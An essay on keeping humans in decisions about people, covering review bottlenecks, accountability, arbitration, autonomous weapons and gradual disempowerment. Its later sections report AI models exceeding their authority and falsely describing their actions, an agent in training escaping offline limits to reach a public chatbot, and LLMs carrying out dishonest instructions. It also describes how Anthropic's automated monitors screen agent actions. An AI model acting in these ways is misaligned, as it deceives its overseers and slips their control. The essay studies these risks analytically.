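Suppose the refund agent improves until a panel of experienced managers can't tell its decisions from their best colleague's. The retailer would then save nothing by paying a clerk to review hospital cases. The woman with the jacket might still feel that a person should have decided, and several arguments support her view.

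The legal scholar Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines most of these arguments and finds that none justifies a general right to a human decision. He defines this as a right to have a person consider the case after a machine has classified someone, since people are always involved earlier in designing the system. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which he explains in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* as a right to be assessed by a good instrument rather than to get the correct answer every time.

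### Someone has to answer for it

A clerk who refuses the woman can explain herself, apologise or lose her job. An AI agent has no job to lose and gives up nothing by apologising. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a sharper version of this point in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, its programmers may have been unable to predict it, its commander didn't choose the target, and nobody can punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

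For most everyday decisions, an organisation can fill this gap. A tribunal made Air Canada compensate Jake Moffatt for its chatbot's mistake without needing to find an employee at fault. Adding a person to each decision can make responsibility less clear because, as Green argues, that person may take the blame for a system she didn't choose. The argument therefore mainly supports having a named owner with real power over the agent. The owner can defend how the agent treats illness in general, but she can't truthfully say that she read this woman's hospital letter, so anyone who thinks the shop owes the customer a human reading will still want a clerk.

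Delegation also affects the honesty of the person giving the instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants earned more money for reporting a higher die roll, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the roll themselves. Others had a machine report it, and instructed the machine by writing explicit rules, choosing its training data, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

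About 95% of people were honest when they reported the roll themselves, compared with 12–16% of those who used the dial. People asked for less cheating when they had to spell out the lie in a rule, whereas the example data and the dial let them profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. The effect appeared whether or not they had chosen to delegate.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for LLMs. The LLMs were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the LLMs' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

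The sums were small. Managers could avoid responsibility by delegating to subordinates long before AI, but a subordinate may refuse. If a retailer gave its AI agent the goal of cutting refund costs, sick customers might lose their refunds without anyone having to order it or carry it out. Better models might refuse such work too, but that would solve only part of the problem, because managers could still set a goal and avoid asking how the machine meets it.

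### Reasons and a hearing

An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and the authorities denied her federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq takes this story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. It is a good argument for a hearing, because the person affected often has information that the system lacks.

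Huq replies that we should judge a system by all its errors, and that appeals to a human can add new ones. Some people who appeal will be like Catherine Taylor, whom the machine wrongly refused, but others will be "Elizabeth Taylors", whom it rightly refused. A reviewer can't always tell them apart, and so may overturn some correct refusals.

For example, suppose a system refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and 100 people appeal, ten of whom were wrongly refused. If the reviewer reverses eight of those ten wrong refusals and fifteen of the ninety right ones, the number of errors rises from 50 to 57. With the same reviewer, appeals reduce errors only if more than about 17% of the people appealing were wrongly refused. An organisation can measure this share, which will vary. In the UnitedHealth case, the success rate that the families report suggests that most appeals had good grounds.

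Huq also argues that a single mistake doesn't by itself mean the state has wronged anyone, since criminal courts accept some risk of convicting innocent people. But those courts also let convicted people appeal. An audit that improves the system next year won't help Catherine Taylor, who needs a home now.

Huq's proposal is least convincing for subjective decisions. Calibrating a machine means comparing its outputs with what turned out to be true, which nobody can do for a question like whether a hospital stay excuses a late return. He confines machine decisions to high-volume work with plenty of past data, and accepts that a person might have a legitimate complaint if an algorithm settled a matter of "normative reasoning". He thinks new reasons are useless where the law lists the relevant facts in advance, but a policy on "exceptional circumstances" doesn't list them.

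On the other hand, the tools Huq wrote about couldn't take a person's explanation into account. A customer can now tell an LLM why she was late, answer its questions and get written reasons. If those reasons actually produced the decision, which remains doubtful, she has had most of what a hearing offers without another person taking part. Human institutions don't always give reasons. The US Supreme Court, for instance, usually gives none when it declines to hear a case.

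### Dignity

Some people find it degrading for a machine to judge them, partly because they object to its crude categories. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on data that can be expressed in numbers, and that this changes the nature of the decision. They add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms might never handle. The point about numbers applies better to a credit score than to an LLM that reads a whole letter. Solove and Matsumi don't think human review is an easy remedy either, since they find that people often do it badly.

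Huq doubts that people who make decisions show more respect than machines do. A welfare claimant may have to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger who assesses her in a few minutes and may simply dislike her. She might prefer a machine's indifference. Most applicants in the Philippine hiring experiment chose the AI interviewer when they had the choice.

A human decision can also treat people as objects. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court relied on human dignity to strike down a provision that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. People would have made the decision to shoot, but the court still objected to what the state would be doing to the passengers.

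In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgement in the same way. A juror could one day be a defendant, and a clerk could one day be ill and miss a deadline. Software could never be in either position, so the argument applies however accurate or humane its decisions become.

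But many human deciders are also unlikely to face the kind of decision they make. A senior benefits official probably won't need benefits, and few judges will ever stand trial. The argument is strong for juries, where ordinary citizens take turns, but much weaker for a refund desk.

### Mercy

Mercy means sparing someone a consequence that the rules would impose, so it needs a decision-maker who can depart from the rules. Sympathy didn't sway GPT-4o in the simulated war crimes appeal, which is an example of how a strict machine could lack that ability.

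Nobody is entitled to mercy, so Huq considers it a poor basis for a right. An institution can still have good reason to leave room for it. A bigger problem is that people grant mercy unevenly. Huq reports that differences between judges' sentences grew sharply after the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, and almost doubled in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too, as they did in the Virginia courts that responded most to risk scores.

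A machine could show leniency more consistently than a person. If the shop tells its agent to accept late returns from anyone who was in hospital, every such customer gets the same treatment. But this is only a wider rule, and it doesn't cover a customer who may be late because her house flooded. A capable agent might see that the flood is just as good an excuse. The refund desk therefore needs someone or something with the authority to make exceptions. A human matters more when mercy carries a personal message, as when a judge tells a young offender that she is giving him another chance.

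### Whose values?

When competent people disagree about what a shop owes its sick customers, the shop's answer partly determines what kind of shop it is. For a city or a country, making such choices is part of self-government. Letting a machine decide, even if it decides well, would take the choice away from the people who have to live with it. If many organisations used the same few models, the companies that train those models would also influence the answers at all of those organisations.

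Communities can choose badly when they reject a machine's decisions. In 2018, according to Huq, community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to stop using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and return to human decisions. The city then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents may have been entitled to make that choice, but it left anyone whose defective pipe stayed in the ground worse off.

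This argument doesn't require a person to decide every case, because people can write a policy and let a machine apply it. But an open-ended policy gets much of its meaning from individual decisions. If the machine makes all of them, a word like "exceptional" will gradually come to mean whatever the machine treats as exceptional. People who want to keep control of the policy have to read some of the contested cases and amend the wording when they disagree with the results.

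Huq shares the worry that machine learning gives more power to states and large companies, but he doubts that an individual right would correct the imbalance. He is probably right, because a human review of one £80 refund doesn't change who trains the model.

### What do people want?

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They ran four online experiments with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. Trust rose when the researchers presented a task as more objective or made the algorithm seem better at understanding emotions. This suggests that much of the distrust comes from people's beliefs about what algorithms can do, which better machines could change.

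*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports that, across nine studies, people disliked machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. They objected even when the decision turned out well. They objected less when the machine only gave advice, but their aversion was hard to remove.

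Newer experiments with language models give a different impression. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults compare moral explanations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing who had written which. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations more highly on most qualities, including trustworthiness. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated GPT-4o's advice slightly above advice from the ethicist who writes a New York Times column.

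These results don't contradict Bigman and Gray, because liking a machine's moral advice is different from wanting it to have the final say. It would be useful to repeat the 2018 studies with people who use current models every day.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq, suggests that the public, which now prefers human decisions, may eventually call for decisions by AI. Huq similarly thinks that what seems dehumanising to us may seem merely sensible to our children. If so, surveys are a weak basis for a permanent rule, but they are still a good reason to offer a choice now, since a process that people distrust has drawbacks even when its results are good.

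### Which arguments would survive a better machine?

The table assumes a machine whose decisions are as good as those of the best human decider, including in unusual cases.

| Argument | Would it survive? | Human involvement it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must answer for the decision | Yes, though an organisation can pay for mistakes | A named owner, and a person for each case where the harm is grave |
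| The affected person is owed reasons and a hearing | Mostly not, if the machine takes in new facts and its stated reasons are the real ones | Someone independent to hear complaints |
| Machines reduce people to crude categories | No | None |
| People should be judged by those who could be judged in the same way | Yes | A person who actually decides |
| Mercy needs someone who can depart from the rule | Only where the act has a personal meaning | A person with the authority to make exceptions |
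| A community should set its own values | Yes | People who write the policy and review contested cases |

The remaining arguments for leaving decisions to people do not necessarily outweigh all other considerations. If a machine made half as many mistakes as doctors in deciding who gets scarce treatment, insisting that a doctor decide would harm patients' health. Those who favour a human decision would then have to explain why that harm is justified, and their case is stronger if the people who would bear it agree.

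### An AI arbitrator

In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private arbitrator, rather than a court, settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers such cases, launched what it calls an AI arbitrator. It handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone.

Both sides must choose to use the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s AI arbitrator. According to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, they submit their claims and evidence, then check that the AI has summarised them accurately. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it as needed and issues the award. *The AI Arbitrator*, by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, calls the system "a supervised workflow" rather than a robot judge,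 and adds that the AAA trained it on past construction awards and examples labelled by experts.

In principle, this arrangement meets several of the moral arguments because the parties have consented, can correct the AI's account of their case, and know who is responsible. Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president, writes that every award "remains the human arbitrator's award", and that the arbitrator must detect and correct any deficiencies.

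How much the human decides in practice is less certain. A dispute about whether a builder's delay was reasonable can be as open as the hospital refund, and an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may lean towards it. Evenchik, Brauer and Martin (2025), in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, describe the AI as "a finder of fact and law", a larger role than the AAA gives it. Data on the share of drafts that arbitrators substantially change would help settle this, as would an experiment in which some arbitrators reach a view before they see the draft.

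The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* claims savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. For a small builder who otherwise couldn't afford to pursue a case, those savings may be worth more than an arbitrator's undivided attention. If both sides understand the arrangement and want it, there is little moral reason to stop them, even if the human arbitrator plays only a small part.

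### Decisions to kill

If any decision should stay with people, it is most likely the decision to use a weapon against someone, because the target hasn't consented to it, can't give reasons against it and can't appeal it.

US policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, which the Defense Department defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has said that "appropriate" is flexible and depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must also review many of these weapons before development and again before use.

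A commander can therefore satisfy the directive by judging where, when and against what kind of target to launch a weapon, even if nobody approves the particular strike. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a lender that set the criteria for its loans but had nobody approve each one would be making solely automated decisions.

In a contract dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it could put technology it had acquired to any lawful use and that a private vendor could not dictate how, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

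Courts have disagreed about the label. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, ruled that it was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one over a designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security tasks. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

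Neither ruling settles whether machines should decide to kill. Anthropic's stated objection is that today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. That objection would disappear if models became reliable enough. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Catholic theologians support the company in court on different grounds, arguing that its position conforms with Catholic teaching.

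The Pentagon can also use the argument about a community's values, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's managers. That is a good reason for elected officials to set the rules on weapons, but a weaker one for making a company supply a product for a use it considers unsafe. Lin noted in an earlier ruling that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude".

Better machines would make the moral question harder. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they wouldn't act from fear or revenge. If autonomous weapons killed five civilians where soldiers would have killed ten, leaving the decision to soldiers would mean five more deaths. Someone who still objects must believe that who decides to kill matters morally, even if more civilians die as a result. Others reply that armies would fight more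 often if they risked fewer soldiers, so fewer deaths per strike might not mean fewer deaths overall. Huq similarly suggests that keeping a human role could restrain the spread of lethal drone use.

International rules on autonomous weapons are still some way off. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, without committing to make it binding. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike targets independently have already been used to a limited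 extent.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Engineers could avoid the ban on unpredictable weapons by making a weapon predictable, but a weapon that targets people would stay banned however accurate it became. Cordula Droege of the ICRC calls the targeting of human beings by machines a moral line that nobody may cross, in Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). Under the ban on targeting people, a machine could still shoot down an incoming missile by itself, but a person would have to decide whether to fire at another person.

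## Will competition and scale push people out of decisions?

A government can require a person to decide whether to fire at someone, and a shop can require a clerk to decide cases involving customers who were in hospital. Either rule becomes hard to keep if rivals gain an advantage by not having it. Machines could then take over these decisions even if nobody concludes that they should.

AI would increase the number of decisions an organisation makes without giving its staff more hours to review them. Organisations that reviewed less would tend to become cheaper and faster than their rivals, but their reviewers would get less practice and fewer people would learn the job. An organisation that later wanted its reviewers back would find them expensive to replace.

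### How review falls behind

Suppose a large retailer's AI agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a clerk needs three minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 500 hours, or a day's work for about 67 clerks. If the agent's workload grows to 40,000 decisions, the retailer needs about 267 clerks. If it keeps the original 67, each clerk has about 45 seconds per decision.

Some of the extra decisions exist only because AI made them cheap. A shop may once have refused every late return because it couldn't afford to have clerks read people's reasons. With an AI agent, it can consider each customer's reasons. No person reviews the agent's decision, but the customer hasn't necessarily lost anything, since nobody considered her reasons under the old rule either.

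Review also becomes a larger part of the time that remains. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, describes what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

An insurance claim might take people eight hours to investigate and two to review. If AI does the investigation ten times as fast and people still do the review, the claim takes 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as before, and review goes from 20% of the total time to 71%. Even an instant investigation would make the process only five times as fast, so a manager who wants faster decisions will try to shorten the review first.

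Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. An automated reviewer now also reads proposed changes. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer seems useful alongside them, but the estimate doesn't show how well it would do without them.

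### Why a company might cut review that works

If a clerk earning €40 an hour takes three minutes to review a decision, each review costs €2, and a company that reviews all 10,000 of its daily decisions pays €20,000 a day. A competitor that makes as many decisions but reviews only 5% of them pays €1,000. Whether the competitor saves money overall depends on who pays for its mistakes.

In the earlier refund example, a review by a clerk who catches 90% of errors prevents an average loss of €3.60, which is more than the review costs. But the retailer saves that much only if it bears the full €200 cost of each mistake. If the customer bears €160 of it and never complains, a review saves the retailer only €0.72. The retailer can then make more money by cutting the review, even though the review still prevents more loss in total than it costs.

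Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, predict that strict human oversight will put companies at a significant disadvantage, perhaps making them uncompetitive. They also expect AI work to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. Their argument rests on economic reasoning rather than measurement, and it is strongest where customers can't see or prove mistakes. If courts made the retailer pay the other €160, good review would become an advantage again. A rule that binds every competitor also reduces the disadvantage of oversight. Under California's law on refusals of care, for example, an insurer can't undercut its rivals by letting software refuse treatment without a clinician.

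Reviewers are also harder to bring back than to remove. If the retailer cuts its 67 clerks to five and later wants the other 62 back, it may have to train new people. Three months of paid training for 62 people, at 150 hours a month and €40 an hour, would cost about €1.1 million. Kulveit and colleagues add that expectations alone can cause a shortage of trained people. A student who thinks AI will soon assess insurance claims may choose another career, even if the AI turns out to be bad at it.

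There is little evidence for this last step. If companies rehire customer service staff, as Gartner predicts, that would show that at least some of the cuts can be reversed.

### What the AI companies' figures show

AI companies are a useful early case because they use their own agents heavily. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Soni's Reuters story, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March.

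"Leads" is the second-highest level on a six-level scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation. At this level, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not reach the top level, full autonomy, in any of the work measured.

Anthropic rated its own work using internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders can't yet check the result. It plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures. The 26% is also a share of work, not of decisions, so a researcher who chooses the question and rejects a bad result may still make the most important decisions in a task that Claude "leads". The rise shows that people are delegating work rapidly, but it doesn't measure how much judgement they have given up.

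In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened, making more than a billion decisions that month, and blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person.

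Spending three minutes on each of those billion decisions would have taken 50 million hours, or a month's work for more than 300,000 people. Most of the decisions were probably too trivial to justify that. But the staff may see only 50 cases because they can't handle more, even if others deserve attention. Anthropic could find out by having people read a random sample of the flagged transcripts that never reached the staff.

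OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that safety concerns can outweigh competitive pressure. OpenAI designed the model to do complex tasks with less human help and planned to release it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company shelved the release in September. In internal tests, the model tended to exceed its authority without checking back, and it sometimes gave a false account of its actions.

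Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Customers may want agents that keep going, which puts pressure on developers to build agents that ask people less often. OpenAI resisted that pressure in this case, but it set the safety standard itself and could lower it.

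An incident with a different OpenAI model shows how slow human intervention can be. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped. An agent that acts once a second could take about 9,000 actions in that time. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better precautions.

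### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI replaces people throughout the economy, culture and government, these institutions could stop serving people. This could happen even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system tries to seize power.

On their account, people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also by being necessary to them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to educate people and avoid antagonising them. Companies need customers with money, which most customers earn by working. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century.

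AI could remove that need. A state that got most of its revenue from AI companies would lose less by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get much of their income from sources such as oil and can become less responsive to citizens because they depend less on their taxes.

People are now protected partly by the discretion of officials, who interpret the law when they apply it, and of soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order. The dishonesty experiments by Köbis and colleagues support the concern that replacing these people with AI could weaken that protection, since language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. But people with discretion often don't use it to resist, as in the Dutch benefits scandal.

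The paper describes a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people may be richer than today but have less influence. They still vote, but politicians rely on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think the severe outcome could plausibly lead to human extinction.

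Several objections are possible, and the paper anticipates some of them:

- New technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work.
- People would notice and use the state to protect themselves. The reply is that companies can use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.
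- Progress may not continue for long enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. That is a lot to assume, because a society in which people are losing their incomes and influence might not stay stable enough to keep building better AI.

The comparison with oil states is also inconclusive. Norway gets a large share of its public revenue from oil and gas and is still a healthy democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its workers, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

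The argument about incentives is persuasive, but it is much less certain how far those incentives would push people out of decisions. Governments already support many people who can't work, and voters can protect institutions for reasons other than economic need. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but their evidence doesn't show how likely it is to begin.

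### The case against fully autonomous agents

One way to resist the pressure is to refuse to build the most independent systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set.

One scale of AI autonomy has five levels. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths, and at the third, it chooses which tool to use and how. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop, but still uses functions that developers wrote. At the fifth, it creates new functions for itself.

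Mitchell and colleagues consider how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits grow, such as the amount of help an agent can give. But the risks to safety, privacy and security grow too, and errors can build on one another over many steps. The move to the top level, where an agent can write its own code, matters most for security. Below that level, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way to contact them that the developers didn't foresee.

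They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports human control, but it also shows that those people were useful because they had other evidence to check. Someone who saw only the first computer's output could have done little more than trust or distrust it.

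Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help us understand human intelligence and make up for human error. Some also believe that artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most things people can) could help with problems like hunger and climate change, and that it would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. They favour semi-autonomous agents and see no clear benefit in full autonomy.

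Their conclusion comes from a review of products and research, not from measured accident rates, so it can't show how much risk each level of autonomy adds. A ban on fully autonomous agents would also do little for the woman with the jacket, because a refund agent that uses only its developer's tools is below the top level and could still decide every hospital case without a person. The ban would protect people's ability to stop a system, but not their part in its everyday decisions.

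### Can people keep control from further away?

Perhaps people don't need to take part in everyday decisions, as long as they set the goals and limits and hear appeals. *When AI builds itself* describes a similar future, the second of its three, in which AI does most of the development work but people choose the direction and judge the results. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading toward this one. In the first, progress stalls, and in the third, AI systems design their own successors while people mostly check the work.

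The retailer with 10,000 decisions a day could staff this kind of control. Suppose its clerks decide the 5% of cases that the policy leaves open, check a random sample of 200 others, and hear 30 appeals. At three minutes for each case and 15 for each appeal, this takes 25 + 10 + 7.5 = 42.5 hours a day. Six clerks could do it, compared with the 67 needed to decide every case.

If the number of decisions grows tenfold, the random sample can stay about the same size, because the precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on sample size. But the open cases would take 250 hours a day and the appeals 75, so most of the extra human work comes from the subjective decisions. The retailer can settle some of these by writing a clearer policy. For the rest, it has to hire more clerks, rush the ones it has, or let the agent decide.

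Control from a distance also depends on agents staying within their limits, which GPT-6.1 Astra didn't do reliably enough. It also requires people to keep setting the goals themselves. If managers ask an AI to draft the refund policy and then approve it unread, they have the same problem as the tired clerk, at a higher level.

Anthropic has some evidence on whether people will remain better than AI at choosing a direction. It selected 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, and asked models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how the session turned out, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the human's choice 51% of the time, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This comparison favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had done badly. In 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models'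 suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

People therefore still have an advantage, but it may not last. If it disappears, companies will have less commercial reason to keep people in charge of setting goals, and the case for doing so will depend more on who should be responsible.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Even a company that wants to keep more human control may hesitate to act alone. Anthropic says a pause by one AI developer would mostly change who leads. It thinks an effective pause would require several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Verification is difficult because training an AI model is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

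In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a call for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also urged a slower pace in September, but that President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

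Decisions about refunds and loans are easier to regulate than AI research or weapons, where countries compete with each other. A national law can bind every lender that serves the country's customers, and an inspector can ask for records of who reviewed which decisions. Competition is therefore a weaker excuse for removing people from these everyday decisions.

### What experts expected in 2023

*The Future of Human Agency* (2023), by Pew Research Center and Elon University, asked 540 experts whether, by 2035, designers would build systems that let people easily control most decisions made with the help of technology. Of these experts, 56% said no and 44% said yes. They were not a random sample, so the split doesn't represent experts in general. They answered in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so their answers reflect earlier expectations more than current ones.

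The essays some respondents wrote for Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* have held up better than the percentages. The computer scientist Raymond Perrault thought human control would matter more as errors became more likely and bad decisions more harmful. He didn't expect machines to take over major personal decisions completely.

The futurist Jamais Cascio expected human guidance to diminish wherever acting first brings an overwhelming advantage. He also described people who believe they are in control but can choose only from the options a system offers. For example, a clerk's screen might show "refund" and "refuse" but not store credit. Cascio thought the harm could be minor as long as people could override the system and choose something else.

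### What would show that people are regaining decisions?

More human reviewers would be weak evidence of a reversal, because the number of decisions could be growing faster. These observations would be more convincing:

- People decide a growing share of the cases that policies leave open, while the total number of decisions also rises.
- Reviewers spend at least as long on each case as before and catch more of the mistakes that their employer plants to test them.
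- Companies hire and train junior staff to make these decisions, instead of relying on people who learned before AI arrived.
- Companies with better human review keep more customers or pay less for liability insurance than rivals that cut it.
- Customers choose agents that stop and ask over agents that finish more tasks but sometimes exceed their authority.
- At AI companies, the number of cases that people examine grows at least as fast as the number of serious problems that random checks find.

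Few organisations publish any of these figures. There is also little public data on how often AI mistakes get past human reviewers, even in AI research, where companies record much of what their agents do.
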